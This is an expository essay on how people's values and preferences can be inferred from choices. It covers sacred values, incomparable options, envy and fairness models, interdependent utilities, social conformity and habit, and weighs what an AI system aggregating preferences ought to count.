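Philip Tetlock's work on *taboo trade-offs* examines how people react when someone proposes such a trade. *What's bad is easy* says the taboo typically arises when people have to express something like freedom in a unit that seems foreign to it, such as dollars. In an experiment that Tetlock and others published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to pay for a child's life-saving operation or spend the money on other hospital needs. They thought worse of him if he had deliberated for a long time, even when he chose the child. These readers faulted him for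 weighing the two at all. If they had objected only to putting too low a price on the child's life, careful thought would have counted in his favour.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They classed people as moral absolutists if they rejected a compromise however great the benefit to their own side. By this measure, 46% of the settlers were absolutists about giving up land, 54% of the students about Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and over 80% of the refugees about the right of return.

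A randomly chosen third of each sample read a hypothetical peace deal that included a compromise of this sort. Another third read the same deal with an added benefit, such as Israel paying Palestine $1 billion a year for ten years. The rest read the deal with a symbolic concession from the other side, such as an Israeli apology for the wrongs done to the Palestinian people.

The added benefit made non-absolutists less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, but it had the opposite effect on absolutists. The symbolic concession softened absolutists' reactions, roughly halving the odds of intense anger and disgust among students, although it didn't make people more confident that the deal would work.

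If the outcome consists only of land and money, none of the three models predicts that adding money will make a deal worse. One repair is to describe outcomes more finely, so that *selling* land is a different and worse outcome than ceding it. This can't fully explain the results, because one of the settlers' deals added a life of peace and prosperity, and that backfired too. Ginges and colleagues also measured anger and support for violence rather than acceptance, so someone furious at the offer might still have taken it.

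A later study gives some reason to think that many would. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* estimated how representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians valued 256 possible deals, and found 55 that both groups valued above the status quo. Common elements of these deals included recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people, and the students in the earlier study had read a very similar deal as a taboo trade. This population-level result is compatible with a large minority of absolutists, but it shows that an issue can be sacred to some people and still negotiable for the group.

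Refusals also complicate surveys that try to put a dollar value on nature. Suppose nine people say preserving a forest is worth $20 to them, and a tenth says it is beyond price. The average is $20 if the economist leaves her out, $18 if he enters a zero, and infinite if he takes her answer literally. Baron and Leshner note that survey designers call such answers "protest responses" and treat them as a technical problem, for instance by asking whether the person would accept a particular sum, yes or no. But if she turns down $10,000, the economist learns only a lower bound on the forest's value to her.

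### How firm are the refusals?

Baron and Leshner suspected that people say "never" without having thought of the hard cases. They asked 50 students about 13 actions, from electing a politician who had made racist comments to building a water system with lead pipes. In 57% of the answers, the student said no benefit could make the action acceptable. When asked to think of a benefit that might justify the action, the students could do so in about half of these cases. In a later experiment, thinking of counterexamples reduced the share of protected values (those people refuse to trade) from 48% to 34%. The share stayed about the same among values that nobody had challenged.

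Setting protected values against each other had a similar effect. Fifty-two people imagined being the US president and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief or the protection of endangered species. When both programmes involved protected values, people said in about two thirds of cases that neither cut would be immoral. But in 23% of cases they said that such choices can always be avoided, about twice as often as for ordinary values.

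Their most telling experiment varied the risk. Forty-nine people judged whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might kill a few of those who ate it, or wipe out wild species, in return for benefits such as less child malnutrition. Baron and Leshner counted a value as protected if the person said the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or not even then. With the benefit certain, these were the shares who approved it:

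| Chance of harm | Value not protected | Value protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

If people gave strict priority to avoiding the harm, every row of the last column would be 0%. Someone who approves at 1 in 10 million and refuses at 1 in 10 behaves as if the harm outweighed the benefit by a finite factor, somewhere between 10 and 10 million.

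She might instead have a constraint that ignores very small risks, and Baron and Leshner raise the possibility that people treat such risks as zero. Another of their experiments, which varied both the amount of harm and its probability, makes this less likely as a general explanation. A rule that forbids any breach shouldn't respond to the amount of harm, but people became less willing to accept the harm as the number of cases rose from 1 to 125, about as much for protected values as for others.

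People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* compared two methods of asking about protected values and reproduced the earlier insensitivity to quantity with one of them. Bartels (2008) found that moral rules affected people's approval of a harmful decision when they judged it alone. When they judged both options together, they responded to the total harm and not to whether it was done or allowed.

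Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". In negotiations, some may only be opening bids. Ginges and colleagues quote a Hamas spokesman who said in 2006 that if Israel apologised for 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. He may have been bargaining, or an apology might have changed what a compromise would mean. *Reframing Sacred Values* explores the second possibility, including framings that let people compromise without feeling that they have sold something.

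The sceptics have a good case against taking every "never" literally, but they can't claim that people will abandon all their refusals. In the experiment with 50 students, only about 10% of the absolute answers changed. When Baron and Leshner let another group choose qualified answers, such as "unacceptable as a general rule, but with exceptions", 34% of answers still ruled out every exception.

### Rules that aren't weights

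Defenders of commitments can accept most of this evidence and still deny that it shows a rate at which people would trade their commitments for other things. A student who says "never cut down an old forest" and then makes an exception for a cure for malaria may have stated her rule too broadly. Her actual rule might be "never for profit", and she would keep it however large the profit. Ritov and Baron found a similar pattern in *Protected values and omission bias* (1999), where some people would sacrifice a value to prevent a loss but not to obtain a gain.

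A person can follow an absolute rule even if all her values are finite. Suppose that when a lie seems justified to her, it is justified only once in 100 times. A justified lie does 10 units of good and an unjustified one does 1 unit of harm. Acting on her judgement then does a net 0.89 units of harm on average, so she does better never to lie, even when she feels sure. She would still lie if an infallible adviser told her that a particular lie was justified. Utilitarian philosophers have long defended firm rules in this way. Baron and Leshner offered this reasoning as an option, but people chose it for only 9% of the actions, so it seems to explain few of the refusals.

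If defenders can narrow the rule after every counterexample, this defence makes the rule untestable, because no behaviour will ever count against it. To make it testable, they have to state in advance which acts and which risks the rule covers.

### Values that can't be compared

Some people who won't name a price don't rank one value above another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. They call this a *preferential gap*.

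The *small-improvement argument* is the usual way to show that a gap differs from indifference:

1. She prefers neither staying nor moving.
2. She prefers staying with an extra $100 a year to staying without it.
3. If staying and moving were equally good, staying with the extra $100 would be better than moving.
4. But the $100 doesn't settle the matter. She still has no preference.
5. So staying and moving were not equally good.

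However, she might have an exact value for each option but notice only differences above some size, like the coffee drinker who can't taste a gram of sugar. If that size is 1, and staying is worth 0, moving 0.9, and staying with the extra money 1.5, she notices that staying with the money is better than staying without it (a difference of 1.5), but not that it is better than moving (a difference of 0.6). All four premises then hold even though every option has an exact value.

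Larger improvements can test this explanation. If she has no preference at first, staying is at most 1 worse than moving, so improving it by more than 2 must make her prefer staying. If she can see the difference that each $100 makes but remains undecided after ten such additions, a single threshold of perception can't explain her indecision. A sceptic can reply that comparing freedom with money is much harder than comparing money with money, so her errors there are larger. Her choices alone won't settle whether the sceptic is right.

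A gap isn't a refusal to trade either, since she would move for enough security and stay for enough money. But if freedom and security vary by degrees, Schmeidler's theorem implies that her preferences can't have such gaps and also be transitive and continuous in both of his senses.

The standard objection is that gaps make a person exploitable. She starts with "stay, plus $100", swaps it for "move" because she has no preference between them, then swaps that for "stay" without the money, losing $100 a year for nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. This works, but her choice between the same two options can then depend on what she turned down earlier. An economist who didn't know about the earlier offer would take that for inconsistency or noise.

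### Which observations would tell them apart

Two choices would be enough to show whether the woman selling her car attaches a fixed penalty to lying, gives honesty strict priority over money, or treats honesty as a constraint on what she does now. In the first, she picks between two answers that might be false, and the one more likely to be false pays more. She picks it for enough extra money if lying has a fixed penalty, but always picks the safer answer if honesty has strict priority. In the second, she can tell one lie now to avoid telling two later. She tells it under either of the first two models, but refuses if honesty is a constraint.

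An experimenter could offer a participant money to lie, hide the amount behind a card, and record whether she turns the card over. She needs to know the amount if she would lie for a large enough sum, but she has no reason to look if she has already ruled out lying.

Ordinary records contain almost no evidence of whether people who refuse to lie are following a strict priority, obeying a constraint or avoiding a large fixed cost. A thousand honest sales in which the seller could never have gained more than $500 by lying are consistent with all three, as long as the fixed cost is over $500. Sellers rarely know the exact chance that a statement is false, and few people have to choose between telling one lie and telling two. People who lie also try to keep it out of the record. Sales records don't show what a seller considered saying but didn't, so someone who rejected a profitable lie looks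 the same as someone who never thought of one.

Promises are harder still, because whether an act breaks one depends on what the person said earlier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a reward function over current states can't easily represent the wish to keep a promise unless the description of each state includes the relevant history.

Gaps in preferences tend to disappear from the data, because a person who has to choose will choose something, and the record then shows a preference. Even if she can answer "I can't say", systems built to learn from such answers treat them either as a near tie or as no information, as Eckersley observes in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*.

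## Envy and other preferences about other people

Many people care about what others receive, but a record of what a person chose and received usually leaves this out. Suppose Ana can earn $40 a day doing odd jobs, or she can work for a firm. On Monday the firm offers her $50, the same as it pays her colleague, and she accepts. On Tuesday it offers her $50 again but pays her colleague $80, and she does odd jobs instead. An economist who sees only Ana's pay will think she contradicted herself.

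Her preferences are in fact consistent and continuous. Her utility is her own pay minus half of whatever her colleague earns above that, so the firm's $50 gives her a utility of 50 on Monday and 35 on Tuesday. Envy instead violates the assumption that a person's utility depends only on what she has.

Leaving out the colleague can also make Ana's utility seem to jump. Suppose he earns the same as Ana until she reaches $60 a day, when the firm gives him a $30 bonus for training her. Plotted against her own pay, her utility climbs to 60 and then drops to 45. She would rather earn $59.99 than any amount from $60 to almost $75. The jump comes from the bonus rule and disappears once the economist describes each outcome by both people's pay.

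### A kink at equality

The best-known formula for such preferences comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. If a person has x and someone else has y, her utility is

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0).

The weight α measures how much she dislikes being behind, which economists usually call envy. The weight β measures how much she dislikes being ahead, which they call guilt. Some economists also speak of "advantageous envy", but Wirt (2026) objects in *Humanomics, Envy, and Social Behavior* that people can envy only someone to whom they feel inferior.

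Ana's α is 0.5. Suppose her β is 0.25 and she has $5. Her utility is 4.75 if her colleague has $4, 5 if he has $5, and 4.5 if he has $6. Both penalties shrink to zero as the two amounts approach each other, so her utility doesn't jump. But an extra dollar for him adds 0.25 to her utility while he is behind her and subtracts 0.5 once he is ahead. The function therefore has a kink at equality, much like the one at a personal goal.

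The weights also determine how much people would pay to change the gap. Someone with a β of 0.5 doesn't mind whether she keeps a dollar or gives it to a person who has less. Someone with an α of 4 would give up a dollar to take $1.25 from a person who has more, but Ana would give up a dollar only if the other person lost at least $3. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is less than 1, since otherwise people would throw money away just to be less far ahead. They also assume that nobody's guilt exceeds her envy. With more than two people, they average the penalties over everyone else.

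Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that people compare themselves with others. In a sample of about 10,000 British people, Clark and Oswald found that workers were less satisfied with their jobs when similar workers typically earned more, holding their own pay and other things constant. This doesn't show what the workers would have given up to close the gap.

### Rejecting free money

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide it as proposed, and if she rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about her own money should accept any positive amount.

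Suppose the sum is 10 units and the offer is s, which is less than half. The proposer would keep 10 − s, so he would be ahead by 10 − 2s. Accepting gives the responder a utility of s − α(10 − 2s), and rejecting gives her 0. She therefore rejects any offer below

10α/(1 + 2α).

This threshold is 2.5 units if α is 0.5 and about 3.3 if α is 1. It approaches 5 as α grows, so even an extremely envious responder accepts an even split.

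With α at 0.5, the utility of accepting rises steadily from −0.2 at an offer of 2.4 to 0.2 at an offer of 2.6, but she still switches from rejecting to accepting at 2.5. An economist who ignored the proposer's share might conclude that 2 units have negative value to her and that money becomes valuable at 2.5. That conclusion would not explain why she picks up 2 units from the pavement.

According to Fehr and Schmidt's review of experiments, 60–80% of offers are between 40% and 50% of the total, and only about 3% are below 20%. Responders often reject low offers. These patterns also hold for large sums, including in an Indonesian experiment where the stake was about three months' income.

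Each responder's answers give a range for α. If she rejects 2 units and accepts 3, her α is between 1/3 and 3/4. Proposers' generosity is weaker evidence about their values, because a selfish proposer will also offer a good share if he expects responders to reject a smaller one.

In some settings, choices contain no information about envy. Suppose nine proposers compete to make an offer to one responder, who can accept only the highest. Fehr and Schmidt prove that at least two proposers will offer her everything, whatever anyone's α and β. No proposer can prevent inequality by offering less, so an envious one might as well outbid the others and end up ahead of them. In experiments in four countries, offers reached this level within about five or six rounds. An economist who observed only such markets could easily conclude that everyone is selfish.

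### Other models and how to test them

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed one of several rivals to this formula, in which people care about their own money and their share of the total. Their function is smooth at equality, but it can produce the same step in the ultimatum game. If a responder's utility is her money minus 40 × (her share − ½)², she also rejects offers below 2.5 units. The two formulas differ much more near equality. If she has 5 units and the other person has 5.2, the inequality lowers her utility by 0.1 under Fehr and Schmidt's function with α at 0.5, but by only about 0.004 under the smooth one.

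A choice that affects only other people can also distinguish the two models. Suppose a woman gets 10 units whatever she does, and decides whether two others get 10 each or 16 and 4. Her share of the total is a third either way, so Bolton and Ockenfels predict that she won't care. Fehr and Schmidt predict that she will choose the even split if she has any envy or guilt, because the uneven split puts her behind one person and ahead of the other.

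Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin use a more general function. When a person has more money than the other, she gives the other's money a weight of ρ and her own a weight of 1 − ρ. When she has less, the weights are σ and 1 − σ. The function is continuous because both versions give the same value when the two people have equal amounts. Fehr and Schmidt's function is the case where ρ = β and σ = −α, but σ can also be positive, in which case she is glad when someone richer gains.

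An experimenter can test the sign of σ by giving her 5 units either way and letting her decide whether the other person gets 5 or 9. She chooses 5 if she is envious and 9 if σ is positive. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) discusses observations that are hard to explain with a dislike of inequality alone, and suggests that people also want to increase the total.

Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes money-burning games, which test whether people will pay to make others worse off. If a player burns the other player's money only when she is behind, envy could be the reason. If she also does it when she is ahead, neither envy nor guilt explains her choice. She puts a negative weight on the other player's money, which is closer to spite.

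People may also respond to what someone meant to do. Suppose a responder gets an offer of 2 units out of 10 from a proposer who could have offered 5, and later gets the same offer from one who had no alternative. The models above that depend only on final amounts predict the same answer both times. In Rabin's 1993 model, people want to reward kind intentions and punish hostile ones, so the responder might reject only the first offer. Fehr and Schmidt accepted that intentions matter, but left them out because Rabin's model was hard to apply and covered only simple games between two people. To learn such preferences from choices, a researcher needs to know both what the other person did and what else they could have done.

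### Comparing 476 utility functions

In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) made the largest comparison of these formulas so far. They had 73 students play repeated games in groups of four to eight, for course credit. In each game, one student chose between two ways of giving points to herself and another student, who privately predicted her choice. Each of the four payoffs was a random whole number from 1 to 5. Students alternated between the two roles and had eight seconds to respond.

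Stanley and colleagues defined 14 features that a utility function might have, such as separate weights for envy and guilt, and combined them into 476 functions. They fitted each function to 6,880 choices and predictions using the logistic rule, then ranked the functions by a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The best function has seven parameters. If option A gives the chooser x and the other student y, and option B gives them x′ and y′, the utility of A is

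v(x − x′)^γ₁ + w(y − y′)^γ₂ − α·max(y − x, 0)^γ₃ − β·max(x − y, 0)^γ₃.

The second-best function scored about 17 points worse, and statisticians usually treat a gap of more than 10 as decisive. Using the same weight for envy and guilt worsened the score by about 233 points, and removing the weight on the other student's points worsened it by about 442.

They then estimated the weights for each student. These are the averages, with the standard deviation across students in brackets:

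| Weight on | In students' own choices | In their initial beliefs about others |
|---|---|---|
| Own points (v) | 0.68 (0.37) | 0.46 (0.45) |
| Other's points (w) | 0.05 (0.27) | 0.15 (0.48) |
| Being behind (α) | 0.02 (0.35) | 0.20 (0.55) |
| Being ahead (β) | 0.26 (0.41) | −0.04 (0.55) |

On average, students' choices showed almost no envy and a good deal of guilt, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed and most earlier studies found. But the students expected others to be envious and feel no guilt. An AI system that learned about people from their opinions of each other would therefore predict more envy than these choices showed.

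These estimates are shaky. The points weren't worth any money, and students met the same partners again, so some may have been rewarding or punishing earlier choices. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of students with a negative weight on others' points, about 27% in the introduction and 51% in the results section.

The study can't show whether utility is smooth at equality. The average estimate of γ₃ is 1.38, and with any exponent above 1, the slope of the inequality penalty falls to zero as the gap closes, which removes the kink in Fehr and Schmidt's model. But all payoffs were whole numbers, so the data can't rule out a jump between those values, as with the tenant's utility at whole dollars.

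Even the estimate of envy depends on the exponents. If they all equal 1, the data can't separate self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt. Consider these two formulas:

- x − 0.5·max(y − x, 0) − 0.25·max(x − y, 0)
- 0.75x + 0.25y − 0.75·max(y − x, 0)

The first describes Ana as self-interested, with some envy and some guilt. The second describes her as caring about her colleague, with more envy and no guilt. Both equal 1.5x − 0.5y when she is behind and 0.75x + 0.25y when she is ahead, so they are the same utility function. Exponents other than 1 let researchers estimate the four weights separately, but the estimates are only as reliable as the assumption that each motive follows its own power curve.

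### When utilities depend on each other

So far, people have cared about what others have. They may also care about how well off others feel, which in turn may depend on how well off *they* feel. Suppose each of two people has a utility equal to her own income plus a times the other's utility:

u₁ = x₁ + a·u₂ and u₂ = x₂ + a·u₁.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives u₁ = x₁ + a·x₂ + a²·u₁, so

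u₁ = (x₁ + a·x₂)/(1 − a²).

If a is −0.5, each person is unhappy when the other does well. An extra dollar for the first person raises her utility by 1.33 and lowers the second person's by 0.67. Her gain is more than 1 because his displeasure also pleases her. If a is 0.9, the same dollar raises her utility by 5.26 and his by 4.74, because each is happy when the other is happy.

The effect of a dollar on utility grows without limit as a approaches 1 or −1. Suppose a is −0.99 and both people have $10, which gives each a utility of about 5.03. Giving the first person ten cents more raises her utility to about 10.05 and cuts the other's to about 0.05. Utility is linear in both incomes, but this change would look like a jump to anyone who measured income in whole dollars. At a = 1 or −1, the equations have no solution for most incomes. Beyond those values a solution exists again, but it makes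 no sense because an extra dollar for a person lowers her own utility.

*Affective interdependence and welfare* (2023) gives a condition that prevents this in larger groups. In some choice of units, small changes in everyone else's utility must have a combined effect of less than 1 on each person's own utility. Even weak ties can violate this condition if there are enough of them. For example, if 11 people each put a weight of 0.1 on the utility of each of the other ten, the total is 1.

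The main problem for inference is that we can learn a person's trade-offs from her choices, but not how strongly the two utilities amplify each other. She ranks pairs of incomes by x₁ + a·x₂, and dividing every value by 1 − a² doesn't change the ranking, so we can't tell whether she cares about the other person's utility or just his income. Noisy choices don't solve this, because someone with a = 0.9 whose utility includes the amplification can choose exactly like someone whose utility is just x₁ + 0.9x₂, if the second person's utility is subject to smaller random errors.

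When a is close to 1, a small error in estimating it also greatly changes the estimated utility of an extra dollar. People with a at 0.98 and 0.99 make almost identical choices, but an extra dollar adds about 25 to the first person's utility and about 50 to the second's. This difference matters if a system adds up different people's utilities to decide who gets the dollar, but not if it only needs to predict their choices.

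### Should envy count?

Suppose an AI system has correctly learned that Ana and two of her neighbours are envious, each with an α of 0.5. All three have the same income as a fourth neighbour, who compares himself with nobody. The system can give him $10 without taking money from anyone. His utility rises by 10, but if the other three compare themselves only with him, each loses 5. Their total loss is 15, so a system that adds up everyone's utility would not give him the money.

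One argument for counting envy is that a system should respect what people actually want. If it leaves out the preferences its designers dislike, it acts on their opinion of Ana's values instead of on her values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that AI researchers often justify adding up people's utilities with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Under the theorem's assumptions, the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individuals' functions, and summing them doesn't remove any envy they contain.

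Envy also resembles other harms people cause each other. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) argues that a socially aligned AI should consider the benefits and harms to everyone in society, not only to the person operating it. If the fourth neighbour's $10 makes Ana miserable, her misery seems to be such a harm, and we would need a reason to ignore it.

In a 1977 essay on morality and rational behaviour, Harsanyi argued that a utilitarian should exclude clearly antisocial preferences, such as envy, sadism, resentment and malice, because utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone. Goodwill towards Ana is a reason to help her get what she wants, but not to help her hurt someone else.

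Harsanyi needed this as a separate rule because better information doesn't necessarily remove envy. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he proposed that ethics should use *informed preferences*, those a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. This corrects the wishes of a patient who mistakenly asks for the wrong medicine. But Ana may know exactly what her neighbour has and still want him to have less.

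*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) also lists preferences about other people's conduct among the problems with aligning AI to revealed preferences, and warns that data about people's choices can reflect entrenched discrimination.

Counting preferences about other people also gives some people more weight than others. If two people each have a at 0.9, a dollar for either adds 10 to the sum of their utilities. If a is −0.5, it adds only 0.67. A system that maximised the sum would therefore favour affectionate couples over envious ones by a factor of 15, even if everyone enjoyed money itself equally. This is a good argument against simply adding up utilities that include either love or envy.

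One compromise is to count the distress that envy causes but not the wish that someone else have less. This seems better than excluding everything, because Ana's distress is part of how her own life goes. But she might turn down the firm's $50 for either reason, or because she objects to unequal pay for the same work. If the system treated her α as pure envy and removed it, it could ignore a fair complaint. To find out her reason, the system would have to ask her or test whether she also objects when a stranger is underpaid.

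Even if the designers excluded envy, they would have to decide what to keep. Suppose the system can take $1 from Ana and give $4 to her better-paid colleague. If it removes the envy term from the first formula above, which describes her as self-interested, it calculates that she loses 1. If it removes the envy term from the second, which describes her as caring about him, it calculates that she gains 0.25. Ana's choices can't show which answer is right, because the two formulas agree on the utility of every outcome when their envy terms are included.

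## Feedback loops between people and over time

Ana's utility depends on what her colleague earns, but he doesn't react to her choices. When people react to each other, a small change can lead to larger ones, and a group can change its behaviour suddenly even though every member's utility is smooth. The same can happen to one person over time if what she does today affects what she wants tomorrow.

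### How an office stops wearing suits

*Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (Brock and Durlauf, 2001) extended the logistic rule to people who want to match others' choices. Suppose thousands of people in an office each choose between a suit and casual clothes every morning. Let m be the share in casual clothes minus the share in suits, so m is −1 if everyone wears a suit and 1 if nobody does. Casual clothes give a worker a utility of h + J·m and a suit gives her −(h + J·m), each plus the usual random error. Her private incentive to dress casually is h, which rises gradually as the weather gets warmer, and J is the strength of her wish to dress like everyone else.

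1. The utility gap between casual clothes and a suit is 2(h + J·m).
2. By the logistic rule, she dresses casually with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2(h + J·m))).
3. In a large office, the share in casual clothes equals this probability. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives m, so

m = tanh(h + J·m).

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. A solution is a level of m that, once workers expect it, leads them to dress in a way that produces it.

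If J is below 1, every h has exactly one solution, and m changes gradually with h. Brock and Durlauf show that several solutions can exist once the pull to conform is strong enough. With J = 1.5, the share in casual clothes depends on where the office started:

| Private incentive h | Share in casual clothes as h rises | Share as h falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 3% | 3% |
| −0.2 | 4% | 82% |
| −0.1 | 5% | 90% |
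| 0 | 7% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 97% |

When h rises past about 0.21, m jumps from about −0.58 to 0.92. Cooler weather doesn't reverse this until h falls below about −0.21, when m drops from 0.58 to −0.92.

When one worker switches to casual clothes, she leads J(1 − m²) others to switch, on average. At m = −0.8, one switch leads to about half a switch on average, then a quarter, and the effect dies out. The tipping point is at m = −0.58, where each switch leads to exactly one more on average, so the effect no longer dies out.

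The change still takes time. If h rises from 0.20 to 0.22 and workers respond to what they saw the day before, the casual share takes about 20 working days to climb from 18% to 32%. About seven working days later, it has passed 85%.

Conformity can also keep the office in a state that most workers like less. At h = 0.1, leaving out the random errors, a worker gets a utility of about 1.1 when everyone wears suits and about 1.4 when everyone dresses casually. But a worker who switches from a suit to casual clothes alone gets −1.1.

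The random errors could equally well represent lasting differences in taste. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes a family of models in which people differ, choose between two options, and find an option more attractive the more others choose it. Each worker then switches at her own level of m, and the office can tip even if these levels are spread smoothly.

### Mistaking the crowd for the person

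Suppose an economist records only the weather and one worker's clothes. The worker dresses casually on 18% of days at h = 0.20 and on 96% at h = 0.22, so by the logistic rule her utility gap has risen from −1.5 to 3.2. The warmer weather added only 0.04 to the gap, and her colleagues' clothes account for the rest. Without data on her colleagues, the economist would wrongly conclude that she has a sharp threshold in her taste for casual clothes.

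Brock and Durlauf list threshold effects in individual behaviour among the patterns their model can explain. Fitting each worker separately would not reveal the error, because every worker would seem to have the same threshold. The error would show up when circumstances changed. In autumn, for example, the threshold would seem to have moved from 0.21 to −0.21. If the worker spent a day at h = 0.22 in an office split evenly between suits and casual clothes, the economist would put the probability of her dressing casually at 96%, when it is actually 61%.

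### Influence, circumstances or similarity

Social influence is hard to identify in data. Pupils at the same school may smoke similar amounts because they copy each other, because the shop next door sells them cigarettes, or because smokers pick other smokers as friends.

Even when nothing hidden distinguishes the groups, influence can be impossible to measure. Suppose that each smoker in a pupil's home adds one cigarette a day to what she smokes, and consider two explanations for the rest:

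- She copies her classmates, adding half of the average number they smoke.
- She ignores how much they smoke, but gets cigarettes from their homes. She adds one for each smoker in the average classmate's home.

In any class, both explanations predict that the number of cigarettes a pupil smokes each day equals the number of smokers in her home plus the class average of smokers per home. If that average is one, a pupil with no smokers at home smokes one cigarette a day, a pupil with two smokers at home smokes three, and pupils smoke two on average. But if a campaign persuades ten pupils to quit, their classmates will smoke less only under the first explanation.

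The economist Charles Manski called this the *reflection problem*, because a group's average behaviour moves with its members' behaviour like an image in a mirror. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1991) showed that whether researchers can measure influence depends on how the facts that determine a person's group relate to the facts that directly affect her behaviour. They can't measure it if the second kind follows from the first. For example, if the only direct cause of smoking is the school's distance from a shop, classmates' behaviour varies only when that distance does. They also can't measure it if the two kinds are unrelated, because then every school has the same average and there is nothing to compare. Researchers also have to know beforehand whose behaviour each pupil responds to.

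Some departures from this simple setting make it easier to separate the two explanations. Cohen-Cole (2004) argues that influence becomes measurable if people respond to several groups, such as their own class and the class next door. A similar approach uses friends of friends, who can affect a pupil only through the friends she shares with them. A curved response like tanh also helps, because a group's average is then not a straight-line function of its members' backgrounds, but this method depends on assuming the right curve.

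Bisin, Moro and Topa, in *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, fitted a model of this general kind to data on teenage smoking. They estimated strong influence within schools and within smaller networks of friends, and found that multiple equilibria were common. If they are right, two schools with similar pupils can have very different smoking rates, and the difference is weak evidence of what the pupils privately want.

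### Eight copies of a music market

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by randomly varying what people know about each other. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), using a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. The two experiments had 14,341 participants, most of them teenagers and young adults in the United States. Participants could play any song. After playing one, they had to rate it from one to five stars and could then download it.

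In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. They assigned a tenth to each of eight "worlds", about 700 people per world. Visitors to a world also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads, so all eight worlds started from the same conditions.

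In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a list with the most downloaded songs at the top. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give these figures for the worlds:

| | Random grid | Sorted list |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of playing the most popular song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
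| Chance of playing a song of middling popularity | About 7% | About 5% |
| Inequality of downloads across the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

The last row is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 if a single song gets everything. In the second experiment's independent group it was only 0.19.

Different songs also became hits in different worlds. Salganik and colleagues report that songs that did best in the independent group rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Sorting the list increased the differences between worlds by about half, though the increase just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

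The researchers assigned people to worlds at random and offered them the same songs, so similar tastes or shared circumstances can't explain why the worlds differed. This is strong evidence that listeners influenced each other. An economist who saw only one world's chart would attribute too much of the ranking to the listeners' tastes.

The experiments are much weaker evidence that popularity changed anyone's taste. In the second experiment, people who saw the download counts downloaded 40% of the songs they played, compared with 38% for people who didn't. The counts may mostly have affected which songs people tried. A listener with fixed preferences could use the counts to choose where to start, since she doesn't have time to play all 48 songs.

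A third experiment fits this explanation. Its 2,930 participants were mostly older, and those in its two worlds played an average of 7.2 songs each, about twice as many as before. Songs' success varied less between these worlds, and Salganik and Watts suspect this was because good songs were less likely to go unheard.

Salganik and Watts also tested the effect of false information. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), they reversed the popularity ranking and let another 12,207 people use the site. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the best songs eventually regained their popularity.

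### Habits

A person's own past choices can influence her in the same way as her colleagues' choices. Suppose the office worker wants to dress as she usually has, and m describes her own past choices over a long period. Her behaviour then follows the same equation, so with J = 1.5 a warm spell can still affect how she dresses long after the weather has cooled.

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy gave the best-known theory of habit in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). In their model, a person's utility depends on current consumption and on a *stock* of past consumption that gradually fades. A good is habit-forming if a larger stock makes the person want more of that good.

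For example, suppose a woman who drinks c cups of coffee in a day gets a utility of

(A + 0.4S)·c − c²/2,

where A is her basic liking for coffee minus its price, and S is her stock. If she thinks only about today, her best choice is A + 0.4S cups. Each day the stock loses half its size and gains that day's cups, so it settles at twice her daily consumption. She then drinks A + 0.8c cups, which means that c = 5A.

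With A at 1, she drinks five cups a day. If a price rise lowers A to 0.8, she drinks 4.8 cups on the first day and eventually 4, so the long-run effect is five times the immediate one. After a long break from coffee, she would drink only 0.8 cups on her first day back at the new price. An economist who ignored her past would see her drink very different amounts at the same price and might decide that she was inconsistent or that her tastes had changed, even though her utility function is smooth and has stayed the same.

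Becker and Murphy's consumers also know that coffee today will make them want more tomorrow, so they cut back as soon as they hear of a future price rise. The model can have an unstable middle level of the stock of past consumption, so that consumption grows if the stock starts just above that level and dwindles if it starts just below. Becker and Murphy used this to explain why people often end strong addictions by quitting all at once.

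### Systems that change what people want

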